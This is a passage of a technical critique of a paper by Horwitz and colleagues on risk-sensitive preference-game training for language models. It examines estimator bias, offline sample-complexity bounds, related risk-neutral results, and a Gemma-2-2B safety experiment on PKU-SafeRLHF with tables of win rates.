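Horwitz and colleagues tested TT-EG in a small simulated game with Bradley-Terry preferences and entropic risk. With m = 15, the squared error of plain extragradient leveled off at about 10⁻⁴, while TT-EG reached about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The advantage had almost disappeared at m = 130. Between 150 and 500 samples, most of the error in both methods came from noise, and at the largest sample size TT-EG did slightly worse because tracking adds some noise.

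The correction relies on an approximation that can be poor when samples are few and losses are rare. For the reckless answer, with eight samples and τ = 10, a calculation not in the paper gives an average bias of 0.18 but an average correction of only about 0.02. When a batch does not contain the careful answer, all eight payoffs are equal and the estimated variance is zero, so the formula gives no correction in the batches where the error is largest. Averaging over many batches reduces the noise in the correction but does not increase its average size.

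TT-EG also stores a separate correction for every response, so using it with a language model would require approximating these corrections. The language model experiments used ordinary extragradient and mirror descent without the tracker.

### Is CVaR free of bias?

Horwitz and colleagues state that the bias is exactly zero for CVaR. They rely on a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which for payoffs is

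CVaR_α(X) = max_t { t − (1/α) E[ max(t − X, 0) ] }.

The best threshold t is the payoff that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. For any fixed t, the expression in braces contains only an ordinary average, so we can estimate it from a sample without bias.

The estimate of CVaR can still be biased if the threshold is chosen using the same samples. In the earlier example of an even chance of 1 or 0, the correct CVaR at α = 0.5 is zero. With two samples and the threshold fixed at 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 after two wins, 0 after one win and −0.5 after two losses, which averages to zero. Choosing the best threshold for each pair of samples instead gives the lower of the two payoffs, which is 1 after two wins and 0 otherwise, so the average estimate is 0.25.

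A fixed threshold avoids this bias, but the estimator can then target the wrong value. For the reckless answer with α = 0.25, the correct threshold is 0.7 and CVaR is 0.42. With a threshold of 0.5, the estimate has an expected value of 0.30 instead.

Horwitz and colleagues propose learning the threshold together with the policy. In a footnote, they acknowledge that estimating the threshold from a finite sample introduces a bias, which they say is of order 1/m for smooth distributions and vanishes at the correct threshold. Their offline analysis also includes a lemma about the bias from maximizing or minimizing over a sample. The correct threshold depends on the prompt, the response and the opponent's current policy, so a language model would have to learn very many thresholds.

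The bias can still be much smaller than for entropic risk. If an algorithm estimates CVaR with α = 0.25 by averaging the worst two of eight payoffs, its average estimate for the reckless answer is 0.44, close to the correct 0.42.

### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

So far, the algorithm could sample new responses and ask the judge about them. In the offline setting, it has only a fixed dataset of n comparisons. Horwitz and colleagues bound how far the equilibrium computed from these data, π_n, can be from the true risk-sensitive equilibrium π*. For entropic risk, with probability at least 1 − δ,

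KL(π* ‖ π_n) ≤ K e^(4τ) log(N/δ) / (μ²n),

where N is the number of possible responses and K is called a constant. Doubling the number of comparisons halves the bound, which is the fast rate that the paper emphasizes. But the other factors can be enormous.

The exponential factor is small when risk aversion is mild. It is about 2.2 for τ = 0.2, but about 2 × 10¹⁷ for τ = 10, the value used in the main experiments. The constant K also contains N³. Two of the factors of N come from covering every pair of responses, and the third comes from converting the largest error into a total error. If a response has 100 tokens and each token has only two options, N is about 10³⁰ and N³ is about 10⁹⁰.

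The proof also requires a minimum number of comparisons for each pair of responses, so that the estimated game is monotone too. This minimum grows as e^(8τ), which is more than 10³⁴ for τ = 10. Horwitz and colleagues acknowledge that these factors are loose and suggest ways to improve them. The theorem also requires a positive modulus μ, which their main experiments may not have.

A more basic problem is that the estimator in the proof averages exp(−τz) over individual verdicts z (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), while the game is defined by exp(−τP), where P is the probability of winning. The estimator therefore treats disagreement between judges as if it were a difference between opposing responses. If a response beats every alternative with probability 0.6, its risk-adjusted win rate should also be 0.6, because its win rate does not depend on the opponent's response. With τ = 10, however, the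 estimator approaches 0.09, even with unlimited data.

The two quantities generally differ, as stated in the proof, but the later steps do not remove the difference. The theorem therefore does not show that more individual verdicts lead to the intended equilibrium.

An algorithm could avoid this problem by first averaging the verdicts to estimate each P and then applying the risk measure. The defining properties of a risk-adjusted value guarantee that if no estimated probability is off by more than 0.01, no risk-adjusted win rate is either. The error at this step would therefore have no factor that grows exponentially with τ. The algorithm would still need enough data on every relevant pair, and the equilibrium could still be sensitive to small errors near the monotonicity boundary.

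The bound is not a usable estimate of how much data is needed to train a language model, because it assumes that each pair of responses must be learned separately. A neural preference model can apply what it learns from one pair to similar pairs.

### Faster learning in risk-neutral games

The corresponding theory for ordinary win rates is further along. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, fit a preference model to a fixed dataset by least squares and compute the equilibrium of the penalized game it defines. Earlier methods added pessimism, meaning that they deliberately lowered the estimated payoffs of unfamiliar responses. Their bounds on the duality gap shrink only as 1/√n. Zhang, Chen and Jiang prove that the KL penalty makes this pessimism unnecessary and obtain a bound of order

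(1/β + 1/β³) × C × log(G/δ) / n.

Here G is the number of candidate preference models, and C measures how well the data cover the relevant comparisons. C can depend on the number of possible responses, N, which does not appear explicitly in the bound. If the preference model had to learn every pair separately from uniformly sampled data, C would be about N². The bound is therefore most useful when the model can generalize between responses.

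The proof depends on the zero-sum property. Errors in the fitted payoffs cancel when both players depart from the equilibrium, so the data only need to cover comparisons in which at least one player uses its equilibrium policy. Risk aversion removes this cancellation, which is one reason the risk-sensitive bound is weaker.

The risk-neutral bound has a 1/β term and a 1/β³ term, and the latter dominates when β is small, although Horwitz and colleagues describe the bound as proportional to 1/β. The two terms sum to 1,010 when β = 0.1 and to about 2 million when β = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used.

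Computing the exact equilibrium is difficult for large models, so Zhang, Chen and Jiang also analyze self-play on the fitted game. The final policy after T steps has the same statistical guarantee, plus an error of order 1/(β√T). *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends both results to games with several steps. Its method works backward from the last step. At each step, it estimates the value of every pair of actions and solves the penalized game. An action that the reference policy almost never takes remains unlikely even if the data overstate its value, so the method doesn't need separate pessimism.

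*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) proves a 1/n rate for some general-sum games, not only zero-sum ones. In these games, a single shared function approximately describes every player's incentives. Preference games with cycles do not generally have this structure, so the result does not establish a 1/n rate for risk-sensitive preference games.

### The safety experiment

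Horwitz and colleagues tested risk-sensitive training using PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired responses labeled for helpfulness and for three levels of harm. They first trained Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, to imitate example answers. They then trained it on preferences with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

A language model trained on general preferences and safety labels judged pairs of responses. It provided the preferences for both training and evaluation, so some gains may be specific to this judge. A separate cost model, not used in training, scored harmfulness. A policy won a combined comparison only if the judge preferred its response and the cost model rated that response as safer.

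The evaluation used four groups of prompts:

- 100 random prompts
- 100 prompts on which the preference and safety labels disagreed
- 100 prompts with the most severe harm
- 136 prompts with the mildest harm

Each policy faced eight opponents: the starting model at five sampling temperatures, which control how random its answers are, and three other small chat models. At the two highest temperatures, the starting model was so weak that every policy beat it on almost every prompt. None of the opponents had been trained to exploit the policies, so the results don't show how close the policies were to an equilibrium.

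The following table shows each policy's average combined win rate on its worst 12.5 percent of prompts, which is only 12 or 13 prompts in a group of 100. "IPO" here means mirror descent with the IPO loss, and "neutral" means training on ordinary win rates.

| Method | Random | Conflicting labels | Most severe | Mildest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.5 ± 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| IPO, neutral | 27.1 ± 12.3% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
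| Nash-MD, neutral | 22.9 ± 7.8% | 28.0% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Extragradient, neutral | 27.9 ± 8.3% | 32.4% | 54.9% | 41.2% |
| IPO, entropic, τ = 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| IPO, entropic, τ = 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| Extragradient, entropic, τ = 5 | 36.8 ± 10.9% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 44.5% |
| IPO, CVaR, α = 0.25 | 36.8 ± 9.1% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| IPO, CVaR, α = 0.125 | 30.8 ± 9.6% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |

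On random prompts, entropic risk with τ = 10 improved on neutral IPO by 10 percentage points. Horwitz and colleagues mention both standard deviations across runs and 95 percent confidence intervals, so it is unclear which the ± values represent. If the two results are independent, their combined uncertainty is 15.5 points, more than the difference. A direct comparison on the same prompts might be more precise.

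They also report changes on the worst 25 percent of prompts, relative to neutral IPO.

| Method | Random | Conflicting labels | Most severe | Mildest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, entropic, τ = 5 | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| IPO, entropic, τ = 10 | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +5.0 |
| Extragradient, entropic, τ = 5 | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.7 | +0.2 |
| IPO, CVaR, α = 0.25 | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +2.0 |
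| IPO, CVaR, α = 0.125 | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 | +0.3 |

Compared with neutral IPO, only entropic risk with τ = 10 improved on all four groups, and each of the other four variants did worse on at least one. With five variants and few prompts, the best result would probably look weaker in a new test. The comparison with neutral IPO also understates how well the extragradient variant did, since it improved on the neutral extragradient results in the previous table for all four groups.

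The evaluation also measures a different kind of risk from the one used in training. Training gave more weight to strong opposing responses to each prompt, whereas these tables show results on the prompts where a policy does worst. A policy that improves equally on every prompt would also do better on its worst ones.

### One opposing response or eight

Both tables are hard to interpret mainly because the neutral policies trained with one sampled opposing response at a time, while the risk-sensitive IPO policies trained with eight. Eight samples make the estimated win rate less noisy even without risk aversion. A fair comparison therefore needs neutral policies that also train with eight.

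Horwitz and colleagues trained risk-sensitive policies and show their results mostly in charts. On random prompts, all the methods that used eight samples had much higher safety and combined win rates than the starting model and the publicly released EGPO model. The risk-sensitive and risk-neutral versions were "largely indistinguishable" on these prompts, so much of the 10-point gain in the first table could come from using more samples.

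Risk aversion seems to matter more on difficult prompts. When prompts involved severe harm or conflicting labels, the risk-sensitive policies had very low win rates on fewer of them than the risk-neutral policies with eight samples. Entropic risk with τ = 10 had the best result on the worst quarter of prompts in three of the four groups. These results are the paper's best evidence that risk aversion itself helps.

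Even in this comparison, the difference could come from how the training examples were sampled. According to the description of the setup, all risk-trained methods used a sampler that put at least four examples from each harm category into every batch. If the neutral methods did not use it, the risk-sensitive policies may have seen more examples of severe harm, which could improve their results on severe prompts without any change to the game.

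Using eight samples also weakens the risk aversion, as the reckless answer shows, so the experiments tested a milder form of caution than τ = 10 suggests. The paper's description of the setup does not give the penalty strength β either, so readers cannot check whether the conditions for convergence or a unique equilibrium hold.

Horwitz and colleagues call their methods "Pareto-dominant", meaning they do at least as well as the alternatives on every measure and better on at least one. They report that the two main risk-sensitive policies matched or exceeded neutral IPO against every opponent on random prompts, with safety gains of 1 to 3 percentage points. But they write in their appendix that the neutral methods with eight samples and a method that reweights harm categories had the highest average safety and combined win rates. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that one risk-sensitive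 variant did well on difficult prompts without an obvious loss in average performance.

### Harm categories and more predictable answers

Two other variants applied risk aversion across harm categories instead of across opposing responses. The first weighted safe, mild, medium and severe examples in the fixed ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8, and the second applied CVaR across the same categories. On random prompts, both did a few percentage points worse than the main risk-sensitive policies. The first is only a limited test of risk aversion across categories, because its weights do not adapt to the categories on which the policy does badly.

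Horwitz and colleagues also break down the results by type of harm, such as violence or privacy violations. The risk-sensitive policies' results were more consistent across these types than the starting model's. But the 100 most severe prompts cover 17 types, an average of about six each, so the worst quarter of a type is often only one or two prompts.

The risk-sensitive policies' results also varied less across repeated answers to the same prompt. Their variance was about a third to a fifth of that of the starting model and the released EGPO model, and lower than that of neutral policies with eight samples. This makes the policies more predictable, which is useful for safety. But it may also mean that they give less varied answers, and the paper's introduction calls for preserving the diversity of responses that different users need.
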